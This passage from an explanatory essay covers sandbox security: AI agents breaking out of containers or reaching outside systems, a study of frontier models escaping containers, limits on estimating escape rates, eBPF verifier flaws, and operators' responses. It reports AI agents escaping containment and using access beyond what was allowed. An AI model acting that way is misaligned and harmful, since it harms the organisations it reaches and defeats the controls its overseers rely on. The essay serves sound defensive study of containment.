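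The two kinds of incident also provide different evidence about the models. An agent that defeats a barrier has done something its environment was set up to prevent. A model that uses an open connection may not have met any restriction, and it may have mistaken the outside systems for part of the exercise. Both kinds of incident can cause the same harm to the organisations reached.

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could escape from containers with known weaknesses in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that leading models often could, and that the public version of the test was too easy for a later model.

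### What incident records can and cannot show

One incident is enough to show that an assumption can fail in practice, and some of these assumptions would have gone untested in any proof. For example, proving that the Security Manager enforced its policies correctly would have been of little use, because hardly anyone wrote a policy.

Incident records cannot show how often sandboxes fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and people rarely count the uses in which nothing went wrong. Suppose two sandboxes have ten recorded escapes each. If the first has run a million hostile programs and the second a billion, the second's failure rate is a thousand times lower, but their incident records look the same.

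An operator who counts runs can put an upper bound on the escape rate. If each run independently has a chance p of an escape, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without an escape, the operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

That calculation holds only if future programs resemble past ones, and hostile programs may not. In March 2026 an operator could have run containers for eight years without an incident, and the formula would have given a tiny limit. A month later anyone could download a program that exploited Copy Fail. The earlier runs were almost no evidence about the new risk, because none of those programs had used the flaw. The operator also has to recognise escapes, or the count of failures will be too low.

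The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look and where. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, a leading automated testing tool for the Linux kernel, on one kernel version for 72 hours. It reached code in the runtime, the verifier and the compiler, but the faults it found were concentrated in a narrow range of runtime failures. A component may therefore have few recorded flaws because the tools test it badly. As AI makes searching easier, the number of known flaws may rise even while the software improves.

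None of the incidents described here was a leak through a covert channel, although such channels worked between virtual machines in a commercial cloud and in OpenAI's October tests. Real attackers may have preferred easier routes or used covert channels without anyone noticing. The records are therefore much better evidence of whether sandboxes prevent unauthorised effects than of how well they meet Lampson's rules of masking and enforcement.

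### What operators changed

Everyone who runs affected software has to install the fixes, but the larger changes mostly left the failed mechanism unchanged. Linux distributions restricted who could use eBPF. OpenJDK moved the boundary from inside the language to outside the process, as browser makers did after Spectre.

Moving the boundary to the operating system makes the kernel's interface more important, but kernel features that support sandboxing can also expose the kernel's flaws. In December 2020, Debian let all users create user namespaces, a kernel feature that browsers and container managers use to build sandboxes. Debian had previously restricted the feature because it exposed more of the kernel's security flaws, but its developers judged that the benefits of wider sandboxing "probably" outweighed this risk. Eight months later they restricted eBPF, which lets users load code into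 the kernel. The two decisions are compatible, because many ordinary programs can use namespaces to confine themselves, while few ordinary users need eBPF. Debian published no measurements with either decision, and the evidence available to it supported only a tentative judgment.

Researchers have proposed ways to make eBPF safe for untrusted users again. *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* adds checks while the program runs, so that a verifier mistake does not necessarily give the program access to kernel memory. These checks bring back some of the runtime overhead that checking in advance was meant to avoid. *SafeBPF* also argues for a second line of defence, since 28 of the 41 verifier flaws it examined concerned memory safety. Neither proposal would guard against every fault that Chen and colleagues found in the runtime, because a program can stay within its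 own memory and still call a kernel function that has a bug.

Marchand and colleagues report that the largest providers of AI agents typically use small virtual machines, or a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers because they are fast and compatible with existing tools. On a machine with an unpatched kernel, software in these containers was exposed to Copy Fail in a way that software in virtual machines was not.

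OpenAI went further in October 2026 and began cutting off internet access while training its most advanced models, Engadget reported. If the connection is really gone, an agent cannot reach another company's systems over the network, however many flaws it finds in its sandbox.
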